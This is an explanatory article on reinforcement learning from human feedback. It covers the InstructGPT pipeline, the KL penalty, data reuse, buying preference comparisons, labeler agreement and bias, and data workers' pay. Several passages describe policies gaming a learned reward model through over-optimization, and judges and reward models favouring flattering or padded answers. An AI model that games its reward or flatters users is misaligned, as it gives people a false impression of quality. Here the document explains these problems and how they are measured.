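# The labour, data and code behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their reuse in later models

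## What an RLHF pipeline consists of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. For language models, the systems behind chatbots, people read alternative answers and mark which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They use the method when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but most people can recognise one.

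An RLHF pipeline starts with a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on large amounts of text but not trained further. A base model has learned to continue text, so it may not answer a request. When OpenAI researchers asked the base model GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing assignments. RLHF is part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a base model after pretraining.

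### One prompt through five steps

Most descriptions of the pipeline still follow *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. One of the paper's sample prompts, which the researchers made up in imitation of what customers typed, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". This section follows that prompt through all five steps only as an illustration, because each step had its own set of prompts and the paper does not document whether the sets overlapped.

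Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. A labeler (a person paid to write, compare, rate or correct model answers) reads the career prompt and writes five decent ideas. The training code then adjusts the model's weights to make each token (a word or a piece of a word) in that text more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI did this with about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model responds to prompts with answers, but their quality still varies a good deal.

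The next step is to collect preference comparisons, each of which records a prompt, two answers and which answer the labeller preferred. OpenAI sampled between four and nine answers to each prompt from its own models, and a labeller ranked them. For the career prompt, one answer might give five usable ideas, another might stop at three, and another might repeat itself. Each pair of answers in a ranking yields one comparison, so a ranking of four answers yields six and a ranking of nine yields 36. About 40 contractors did the labelling for the whole project, with written instructions and a shared chat room for questions. The rankings covered about 33,000 training prompts.

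The third step trains a reward model on those records. It starts as a copy of the SFT model without its last layer, and it outputs a single score instead of text. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two answers' scores reflects the odds that a labeler prefers one to the other. A one-point lead corresponds to a labeler preferring the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. A score means little without another to compare it with. The reward model can be smaller than the model it scores. OpenAI used only reward models with 6 billion parameters, even for a language model with 175 billion, because this saved computation and larger reward models could be unstable in training.

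The next step is reinforcement learning itself. The language model being trained, called the policy, receives the career prompt without a human answer and samples its own answer, called a rollout. The reward model scores the rollout, and an algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, which involved no labelers.

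The career prompt can't be used for evaluation, because the model has already trained on it. OpenAI split its prompts by customer, so the test prompts came from customers whose text was never used in training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons (plus or minus 3 points), and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix designed to make it follow instructions. On public benchmarks, however, the plain PPO models did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Labelers' ratings alone would probably not have revealed this decline, because the ratings changed little when OpenAI adopted a remedy for it.

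A project can repeat the middle steps of this sequence, collecting comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy. In practice, most of OpenAI's comparisons came from its SFT models and only some from PPO policies.

### The objective and the KL penalty

The reinforcement learning step looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

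E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, and y is an answer sampled from the policy π, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to each prompt. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and E is the expected value, the average over many prompts and sampled answers. π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from, normally the SFT model.

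KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, the code divides each sampled answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, takes the logarithm, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. β sets how heavily the divergence is penalised, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was in the reference model carries a penalty of about 2.3 times β, so the change is worthwhile only if the answer brings at least that much extra reward.

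*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for reuse, because a reward model is an approximation fitted to particular texts, and its scores can be wrong for texts that are very different. The result is over-optimization, in which the score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

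InstructGPT's final recipe added another term to remedy the benchmark losses. It rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues also tried raising β, but this cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests. A team that wants to use the extra term needs access to pretraining text as well as human judgements.

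In classical reinforcement learning, the reward is part of the environment, like the points in a video game, and the designer of the learning system cannot change it. RLHF replaces this fixed reward with a learned model, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists among the main differences from the standard setup. The designer gains control over the reward but also has to build it.

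### Where the method came from and where it stands

People had trained software agents with their own ratings since at least 2008, but in simple settings. Harder tasks required too much feedback, since an agent learning a video game needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the amount needed by fitting a reward function to a small number of human choices and training the agent on that function. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long, from Atari games or simulated robots, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough. Most of the standard tasks needed between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of it. Collecting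 choices throughout training also stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons, a reward model and PPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated examples. Part of the advantage came from the trained models' longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered the preference rate by only about 5 points. The team also published its 64,832 comparisons for others to use. InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the varied requests that customers made, and OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

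By 2026 RLHF is "just one piece of post-training", in the words of the RLHF Book, the online edition of Lambert's text. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. A program returns the same score every time at almost no cost and gives a policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward does, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. For some open-ended tasks developers use rubrics, written lists of criteria against which another model grades each answer, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) placed RLHF last of eight training stages,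 so that the reward most open to gaming would act on the model for the shortest time. That stage raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, although another fine-tune of the same base model scores 60.3%. The pipeline used no new human annotation.

### What each step needs and leaves behind

The table lists the components of an RLHF pipeline like InstructGPT's. A model endpoint is a running copy of a model that other software can query. Accelerators are GPUs and similar chips used to train and run models.

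| Step | People and written guidelines | Interface, endpoints, data store | Training code and accelerators | Tests | What a later project could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Labelers who write answers; a guide to what a good answer looks like | Writing form; store for prompts and answers | Code for imitation training; accelerators for the full-size model | Results on unseen examples; screening for duplicates and personal data | Prompts, example answers, the guide, the SFT model |
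| Preference comparisons | Labelers who rank; ranking instructions; staff to answer questions | Ranking screen; endpoints that supply answers; store for prompts, answers and choices | No training; accelerators to run the endpoints | Agreement among labelers and with researchers | Comparisons, instructions, the interface, an experienced team |
| Reward model training | Engineers | Access to the stored comparisons | Code that fits scores to choices; fewer accelerators if the reward model is small | Accuracy on comparisons kept out of training | The reward model and its code |
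| Reinforcement learning | Engineers | Prompts without answers; endpoint or local copy of the reward model | Code that samples, scores and updates; accelerators for several models at once | Reward and KL divergence over time; people reading samples | The policy, the code and settings, scored rollouts |
| Evaluation | Labelers who rate; rating instructions | Rating screen; endpoints for the new model and a baseline; unseen prompts | Benchmark code; accelerators to run the models | Checks that test prompts did not leak into training | Test prompts, benchmark code, baseline results |

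An RLHF project uses up labour and accelerator time. It leaves behind mostly files (text, code and weights), along with whatever the staff and labelers have learned. At first, the pipeline needed little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that training their largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) and training the PPO model took 60, which together is less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. These figures leave out the labelers' work, and newer pipelines can use much more computation. Chang and colleagues ran their SFT stage alone on 512 GPUs.

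### New versions and new generations

A later project's starting point determines how much of the table's last column it can use. The project may be a new version, which is a new fine-tune of the same base model, or a new generation, which is built on a different base model.

Versions of the same base model can differ a great deal. Chang and colleagues compared three models made from GLM-4.5-Air-Base on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions. Their own model scored 76.9, the official release 33.6 and INTELLECT-3 29.3. The RLHF Book gives a similar example from the Allen Institute for AI, whose small model OLMoE Instruct rose from an average benchmark score of 35 to 48 when the institute redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

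Nearly everything in the column could be reused for a new version. The answers in the stored comparisons came from a model closely related to the new policy, so they probably resemble what it will write. Stiennon and colleagues reused comparisons in a similar way within a single project, retraining on all those gathered so far each time a new batch arrived. With InstructGPT, too, one version supplied data for the next. Customers seldom typed instructions into plain GPT-3, so labelers had to write the prompts for the first version. OpenAI released that version in beta in early 2021, and customers' prompts to it made up 26,584 of the 33,207 training prompts for the later reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning.

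When developers move to a new base model, they can't reuse the weights of the old SFT model and the old policy. Those weights are modifications of the old base model, so the new one needs its own training. The comparisons and the reward model can be reused, but they may not suit the new model, because a stronger base model may write answers unlike any that the labelers judged. The KL penalty does little to help, because it keeps the new policy close to its own reference model, and the old reward model was not trained on that model's answers either.

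Example answers seem easier to reuse across models. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned on nine million public examples, and several of the source datasets contain answers sampled from DeepSeek, Qwen and other models outside the GLM family. Whole recipes can be reused too. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, an openly documented sequence of post-training stages, has worked on three families of base model (Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and SmolLM). However, one stage uses on-policy preference data, meaning comparisons of answers from the model in training or a close relative, so a team that follows the recipe exactly has to gather new judgements for each base model. Code also depends on the base model. Chang and colleagues chose their base model partly because it came from the same group as their training software, and they left its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and chat format unchanged.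 With a less well-supported base model, they would have had to do some engineering before training.

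## How preference comparisons are commissioned, collected and checked

A team that needs new judgements for a new base model usually buys them from a vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers for AI developers. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, describes such a purchase from the buyer's side. It is one practitioner's account of a seller's market, and little public evidence exists to check it against. He knows of no developer that, by 2026, had released an open model with all its human preference data and collection methods.

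### The purchase, step by step

Vendors can organise only so many labelers at a time and favour well-known customers with large budgets, so a newcomer may have to wait. They often discount the first batches to win a customer over. In *Llama 2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert quotes Meta's finding that data from different vendors led to markedly different model performance. Meta's staff therefore checked 180 examples by hand.

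The default contract terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data openly, sometimes in the fine print. These terms need not stop a company from reusing the data for its own next model, but they can stop everyone else from using it. Lambert also describes a recurring pattern of vendors failing to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. A buyer therefore has good reason to specify in writing beforehand what counts as an acceptable batch and what happens to batches that fall short.

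Buyer and vendor then agree on dates and on the guidelines, which are long documents that set out priorities and corner cases. Vendors schedule their labelers weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book labelers for mathematics or coding weeks in advance. A team whose model won't be ready in time can't always postpone the work.

Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, reading the early batches to find where labelers have understood the guidelines differently, and then narrowing the task. It should expect to discard a larger share of these batches than of later ones. By week four or five, the data should visibly improve the model. If the vendor delivers at an even pace, a buyer who sees no improvement by the end of week four has only a third of the budget left to correct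 the problem.

Because of this schedule, the training code has to be ready before the first batch arrives. Within about a week, the buyer has to load the batch, train a reward model and a policy on it, evaluate the policy, and tell the vendor what to change. Ideally the buyer also puts the improved policy behind the endpoint, so that labelers compare the current model's answers in the next batch. A team that spends the first three weeks writing a data loader gets half its comparisons under untested guidelines, on answers from a model it has since replaced. Lambert warns that data often go stale when they don't fit into an existing pipeline. First-time buyers can reach the last weeks without any gain on their evaluations and still have to collect comparisons from endpoints they don't trust. In a later Interconnects post, he mentions that an attempt at Hugging Face, on a small paid contract,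 failed.

Lambert thinks even experienced developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model.

### What one comparison costs

Lambert estimates that Meta's preference data for Llama 2 would have cost about $25 million at market rates. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for that model, so each would have cost about $17.60.

This outsider's estimate is shaky. The same Interconnects post also gives the figures "$20million" and "$8million+", with a note that Lambert was off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. His later post puts Meta's spending at $10–20 million plus. Across all these figures, the price per comparison ranges from about $6 to $18. Lambert started from market rates, so dividing his total by the number of comparisons mostly gives back the rate he assumed, and Meta may have paid something quite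 different.

The price also covers work beyond choosing the better response. Meta's labelers wrote the prompts themselves, held conversations that averaged almost four turns, and recorded how strong each preference was. The price includes the vendor's share on top of the labeler's pay.

At $6 to $18 per comparison, a $500,000 contract buys about 28,000 to 83,000 comparisons. Lambert's rule of thumb used to be 100,000 preferences for a whole RLHF project, but he now considers it out of date.

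### InstructGPT's labelers and guidelines

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is still the best-documented example of a labelling operation. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the vendor Scale AI, and Ouyang and colleagues describe the selection process. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how closely the candidates' flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flags and on rankings and an average grade of 6, and made the final choice subjectively.

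A screening test of this sort selects people who already judge as the researchers do. The team therefore hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the test, and didn't use their work for training. These labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened group did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6%. The screening was mainly meant to find people who would notice harmful text, and it doesn't seem to have made the labelers more consistent.

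The guidelines changed over the project. Labelers producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what the researchers cared about most. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness in training because the alternative meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones labelers used to grade the finished policy. Anyone who reuses comparisons needs to know which guidelines the labelers were following, which a file of prompts, answers and choices doesn't show.

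Under the evaluation guidelines, a labeler could prefer a less truthful or more harmful answer only if the difference was slight, the answer was much more helpful, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or loans. In borderline cases, labelers were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The researchers stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because labelers had to speculate about how someone would use the text. They asked instead about features of the text itself, such as violent content or insults to a protected group.

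### Designing the labelling screen

Labelers can rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, or rank answers against each other. Most developers train on rankings and keep ratings as extra information. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons, for example by pairing the highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. InstructGPT's labelers did both. They first graded each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, then dragged the answers into ranks.

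Ranking many answers at once reduces the reading needed per comparison, because a labeler who ranks nine answers supplies 36 comparisons. These are less useful than 36 comparisons from separate prompts, since they all reflect one person's view of one prompt, and misreading a single answer can affect eight of them. Meta showed labelers two answers at a time for Llama 2, mainly to get a greater variety of prompts.

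Developers also have to decide whether to allow ties. A typical five-point scale runs from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so labelers had to favor one answer. Forcing a choice gives every pair a usable label, but when two answers are equally good, that label is close to random. OpenAI encouraged ties for answers of similar quality. For Llama 2, Meta required labelers to choose but let them rate the difference as negligible.

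Many projects record how strongly people prefer one answer to another but keep only which answer won, although the strength can help in training and testing models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded preferences were better calibrated, with less confident predictions where the difference between two answers was subtle. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who had called one answer "much better" preferred the same answer three days later 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to test models on and used only the strong ones.

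When the prompt is a conversation, labelers usually compare only the answers to the last message. They can also compare answers at every turn and continue the conversation from the one they prefer, so one conversation yields several training prompts. Lambert passes on a question inspired by John Schulman, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers. A labeler who has just typed an opinion may favour the answer that agrees with it. Having a second person judge would avoid this, but it makes live conversations impractical because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

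*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that used both stored and live conversations. For stored conversations, labelers read an exchange from internal testing or real use and judged the final answers. These conversations show what users really ask, and no model has to be running while the labeler reads. For live conversations, labelers talked to the character themselves and judged its answers after each turn. This let them probe for particular failures, and Meta had some labelers mildly provoke the characters to see whether they stayed in role. Labelers' choices in live conversations were harder to predict. The latest reward model in the report matched 74.6% of choices on stored conversations and 65.0% on live ones.

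Small details of the interface may also matter, though few people have studied them. Lambert suggests, for example, that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast.

### How often labelers agree, and what that implies

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. The researchers on the earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other at about the same rate, 73%, so the labellers' disagreements don't mean they were careless. In *TaP* (2025), three PhD students who labelled 300 pairs reached nearly 80% agreement, above the 60–75% range that the paper gives for comparison.

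Disagreement limits how well any reward model can predict labels. Suppose that each pair of answers has one true preference, and that each labeler independently picks it with probability q. Two labelers agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². So

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

This rearranges to (2q − 1)² = 0.46, which gives 2q − 1 ≈ 0.68 and q ≈ 0.84. (The other solution, 0.16, would mean that labelers are usually wrong.) A reward model that always chose the better answer would match only about 84% of single labels. The remaining 16% would count as the model's errors even though the labelers made them.

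The calculation assumes that a fixed true preference exists, that all labelers are equally accurate on all pairs, that their mistakes are independent, and that there are no ties. None of these assumptions is quite right. The assumption of equal accuracy on all pairs affects the result most. Suppose instead that 46% of pairs are so clear that everyone chooses alike and the other 54% are toss-ups. Labelers would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but the best possible reward model would now match only 73% of labels.

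Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from four-fifths of their labelers. The models matched 72.4% of those labelers' choices and 69.6% of the remaining fifth's. If the highest achievable accuracy is 84%, the models could improve a lot, but if it is 73%, they could barely improve. The true limit is probably somewhere in between, because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Lambert notes in his Interconnects post that the Llama 2 reward models were right 65–70% of the time overall, but 80–90% of the time on pairs where labelers saw a significant difference.

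Labelers' errors are probably not independent either. If labelers share a bias towards long answers, they will agree more often without being more accurate, and a reward model that learns the same bias could match more of their labels than a perfectly accurate one would.

People don't reliably agree even with themselves, which casts doubt on the idea of a fixed true preference. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs again after three days, they preferred the same answer only 68.0% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is at least 10 points either way, and the pairs were about how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a person, which is more a matter of taste than most requests. Still, InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other more often than these participants agreed with themselves.

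### One label or three

One remedy for noisy labels is to have several people judge each pair, but this multiplies the price. Nie and colleagues tested where the extra labels are useful, using pairs from user conversations that three annotators had judged independently. They made three training sets from the same judgements: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every judgement including the contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair. They then tested the resulting reward models on single random labels and, separately, on unanimous pairs. In the table, pointwise models score one answer at a time, and pairwise models read both answers together.

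| Training data | Pointwise, single labels | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, single labels | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All judgements | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random judgement per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The pointwise models gained about a point at best from training when tested on single labels, but about 4 points on unanimous pairs. The pairwise models gained around 2 points on single labels and 5 to 6 on unanimous pairs. A team that tested only on single labels might have concluded that its new data were useless.

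Some of this follows from the simple model above. If labelers are right with probability q, each point of real improvement appears as only 2q − 1 points when measured on single labels. With q at 0.84, a real gain of 4 points would appear as 2.7. Meta's pointwise gain shrank more than that, perhaps because the annotators were judging how engaging an answer was, which people differ widely on. The unanimous pairs are also easier, so they are a weak test of how a reward model handles close calls.

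The models trained on one random judgement per pair did about as well on the unanimous test as those trained on the carefully agreed pairs, presumably because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out over many examples. The table has no margins of error, so differences of half a point are not enough to rank the three training sets. Nie and colleagues add that tasks which depend on factual precision may need stricter agreement.

 

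This suggests buying one label per pair for training and three per pair for a test set. At $17.60 a label, a test set of 1,000 pairs would cost about $53,000, roughly a tenth of Lambert's example contract. If q is 0.84, all three labelers would agree on about 600 of those pairs, and they would be right on 99% of the pairs they agreed on.

Researchers can compare single and multiple labels only if each annotator's answer has been kept. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should publish individual labels instead of averages, and should study ties as real expressions of indifference. HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset from Nvidia, at first contained only the mean of five annotators' scores, but an update added the individual scores. Developers can use these to train a reward model that represents disagreement among annotators.

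### Checking labelers without an answer key

In older labelling work, such as marking which photos contain a cat, a manager can include questions with known answers and count the mistakes. This is harder with preferences, because two careful people can legitimately choose differently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets and ask how a company can tell a careless labeller from one with different tastes. In their model, a labeller either reads a pair of responses carefully and chooses as a random member of the population would, or chooses by coin toss without reading them.

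The usual way to check a labeler is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. If 70% of people prefer the first answer in each pair, a careful labeler and a careful expert will agree on 58% of the pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone tossing a coin will agree with the expert on 50%. To tell 58% from 50% with reasonable confidence, the expert has to judge around 150 pairs for each labeler.

Liu and colleagues propose checking labelers against themselves instead. A careful labeler with steady preferences should make the same choice when shown a pair again, while someone choosing at random will do so only half the time. If careful labelers repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as in the three-day test, about 30 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish them from random choosers. However, the method would miss a labeler who always picks the longer answer without reading either one, because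 those choices are perfectly consistent. A vendor therefore still needs some expert review or a few pairs with a clear right answer.

The same paper compares two ways to tie pay to such checks. A company can pay a bonus to labelers whose score passes a threshold, or raise pay steadily with the score. Both achieve less than the company could if it saw everyone's effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its size with steadily rising pay, and to a little under half with a threshold bonus. These are theoretical results about labelers who weigh effort against money, and real labelers have other reasons for working well or badly.

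Some bad data are easier to spot. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* removed 151 of its 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The buyer can also test a whole batch by training on it and seeing whether the model improves, but this reveals little about any one labeler because the training mixes everyone's work together.

### Length, formatting and flattery

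Careful labelers can still share habits that have little to do with quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many open reward models. People chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it.

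A preference for lists may be reasonable, since lists are often easier to read, but a reward model can turn a mild preference into a near-rule. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen only one feature, and asked three people to judge each of 100 such pairs per feature. The reward models they tested preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred it too, so the models contradicted the human majority on structure in only about 15% of cases. On jargon and vagueness, they contradicted it more than half the time.

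With flattery, by contrast, the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did (around 50% of the time), but general-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose them 75–85% of the time. Lambert thinks flattery is harder to deal with than length or formatting, because it reflects a human weakness that buyers seldom think to cover in the guidelines.

Length and formatting are easy to count. Nie and colleagues filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't learn to rely on either. They also kept a growing list of stylistic features, including stock phrases such as "I feel like...", and compared how often each appeared in chosen and rejected answers. They tracked the same features in the model's answers after each training stage. When one version of the model began to overuse emojis, they changed the guidelines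 and the mix of data.

For features that are harder to count, Bharadwaj and colleagues added artificial pairs to the training data, always marking the exaggerated version as worse. After this extra training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

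## The labelers: who they are, what they are paid and how they are treated

Pay, time limits and job security affect how carefully a labeler reads two answers. Labelers belong to a larger group, usually called data workers, who also moderate social media, transcribe speech and rate search results. Much of the evidence about labelers' conditions covers this whole group, whose size is unknown. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, puts the number of workers behind the big AI models at probably tens of thousands, though vendors claim far more.

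### From crowdwork to credentials

Around 2022, developers used small groups of contractors, like InstructGPT's, but also relied on people in Asia, Latin America and Africa for much of the simpler labelling. They hired these workers through crowdwork sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employed labelers in Kenya. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* puts their pay at less than $2 an hour.

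ChatGPT became fluent because thousands of people, hired by vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI, wrote example answers and graded the chatbot's own. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a magazine feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that by early 2025 people in the industry worried that this grading produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Coding was the exception, because software can check whether code works. For other professions, developers began paying practitioners to write detailed criteria for good work. Vendors now advertise for lawyers, bankers, chefs, police sergeants, wildlife scientists and experts in the humour of young teenagers.

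Mercor, a vendor founded in 2023, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, though a number that large probably includes everyone who has signed up.

Well-educated people worked as labelers before vendors began recruiting for education and sometimes paying extra for it. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform workers in Europe, many of them highly educated people who were migrants or had family to care for. Vendors don't always use the education they recruit for. One biologist with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her vendor had wanted experts in particular fields, but that she ended up doing the same tasks as people without advanced degrees.

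The specialists haven't replaced the lower-paid workforce. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms*, published in February 2026 by Germany's development agency, GIZ, still called Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia crucial to AI development.

### From the developer to the worker

When a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, it asks a vendor for chemistry data, and the vendor recruits chemists. Scale AI does this through its subsidiary Outlier, and Surge AI through its site DataAnnotation. Mercor began as a jobs site that matched overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to training data because so many AI developers asked it for professionals. People on these platforms work from home, usually as independent contractors. Labelers at outsourcing firms instead work in an office under managers, as ICCR's *Exploitation of Data Workers* explains.

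Outsourcing companies sometimes get workers through other companies. Google pays GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, to rate its AI products. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing companies. AWU-CWA and TechEquity suspect that GlobalLogic makes these companies bid against one another. Many of the staffing companies' temporary employees get no paid holidays, and their contractors get neither paid holidays nor sick pay.

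Vendors' revenue gives some idea of how much developers spend. Surge AI took in $1.2 billion in 2024, according to *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* by circe, who trains language models for a living. Mercor's revenue has grown faster, from an annualised $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The news site bianet put the annualised figure at roughly $2 billion by June 2026. Dzieza puts developers' combined spending on professionals at "billions of dollars", with about half a dozen developers awarding contracts worth tens of millions each.

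Mercor's $2 billion is gross revenue, so it includes the money that goes to workers. Moneywise, citing a Bloomberg report, says Mercor pays its contractors more than $2 million a day, or over $730 million a year. Divided among 30,000 people a week, that would be about $470 each per week, if the two figures cover the same period. An average that low suggests many people on the platform work part-time, or for much less than the rates quoted in headlines.

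Workers seldom learn whose model they are training. Managers refer to "the client", projects have codenames, and contracts forbid workers to describe the work in any detail. Developers have a commercial reason for the secrecy, since the instructions reveal what they are trying to improve. It also keeps pay down. Matthew McMullen, an executive with long experience in the industry, told Dzieza that workers can't demand what they're worth if they can't prove what they have done.

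### What labelers earn

Labelers' pay ranges from under $2 to $1,000 an hour. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earn hundreds of dollars an hour. The $1,000 figure comes from Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

| Work | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourced labelling in Asia, Latin America and Africa | Under $2 | Just Tech |
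| Rating for Telus in the US, 2025 | $12–14 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Data work in the US, survey median, 2025 | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Mercor, late 2025 | $21, then $16 | Dzieza |
| Copywriting, as advertised to a Mercor recruit | From $45 | Dzieza |
| Mathematics on Outlier | $50 for writing problems, $25 for reviewing them | circe |
| Work for PhD holders through Scale AI, as advertised | $80 | circe |
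| Some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors | Hundreds of dollars | Bloomberg Law |
| Highest reported rate | $1,000 | Advisor Perspectives |

Advertised rates can be misleading because labelers may not be paid for all their work. R, a student and friend of circe's, worked for Outlier. He gave a model a mathematics problem with a single final answer, and the model tried to find the reasoning that led to it. He marked the first wrong line and corrected it, and the model tried again from there. A problem typically needed three or four corrections. If the model solved it quickly, Outlier judged the problem too easy and paid him nothing for it.

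Half of R's tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50. If both kinds of task take equally long, a worker averages $37.50 an hour. Adding one unpaid hour of failed problems for every two paid hours lowers the average to $25. R had also spent two unpaid hours on onboarding.

### One job, from interview to cancellation

Katya (a pseudonym), an unemployed content marketer whom Dzieza interviewed, answered an advertisement that led her to Mercor's site. An AI called Melvin interviewed her over video, asking specific questions about her CV. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, provided that she signed a contract, passed a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to bianet. Because software conducts the interviews, vendors have little reason to limit their number.

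Mercor added Katya to a Slack group where hundreds of people were already working. For each task, she wrote a prompt, an ideal answer and a checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. She enjoyed the work and the pay was good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

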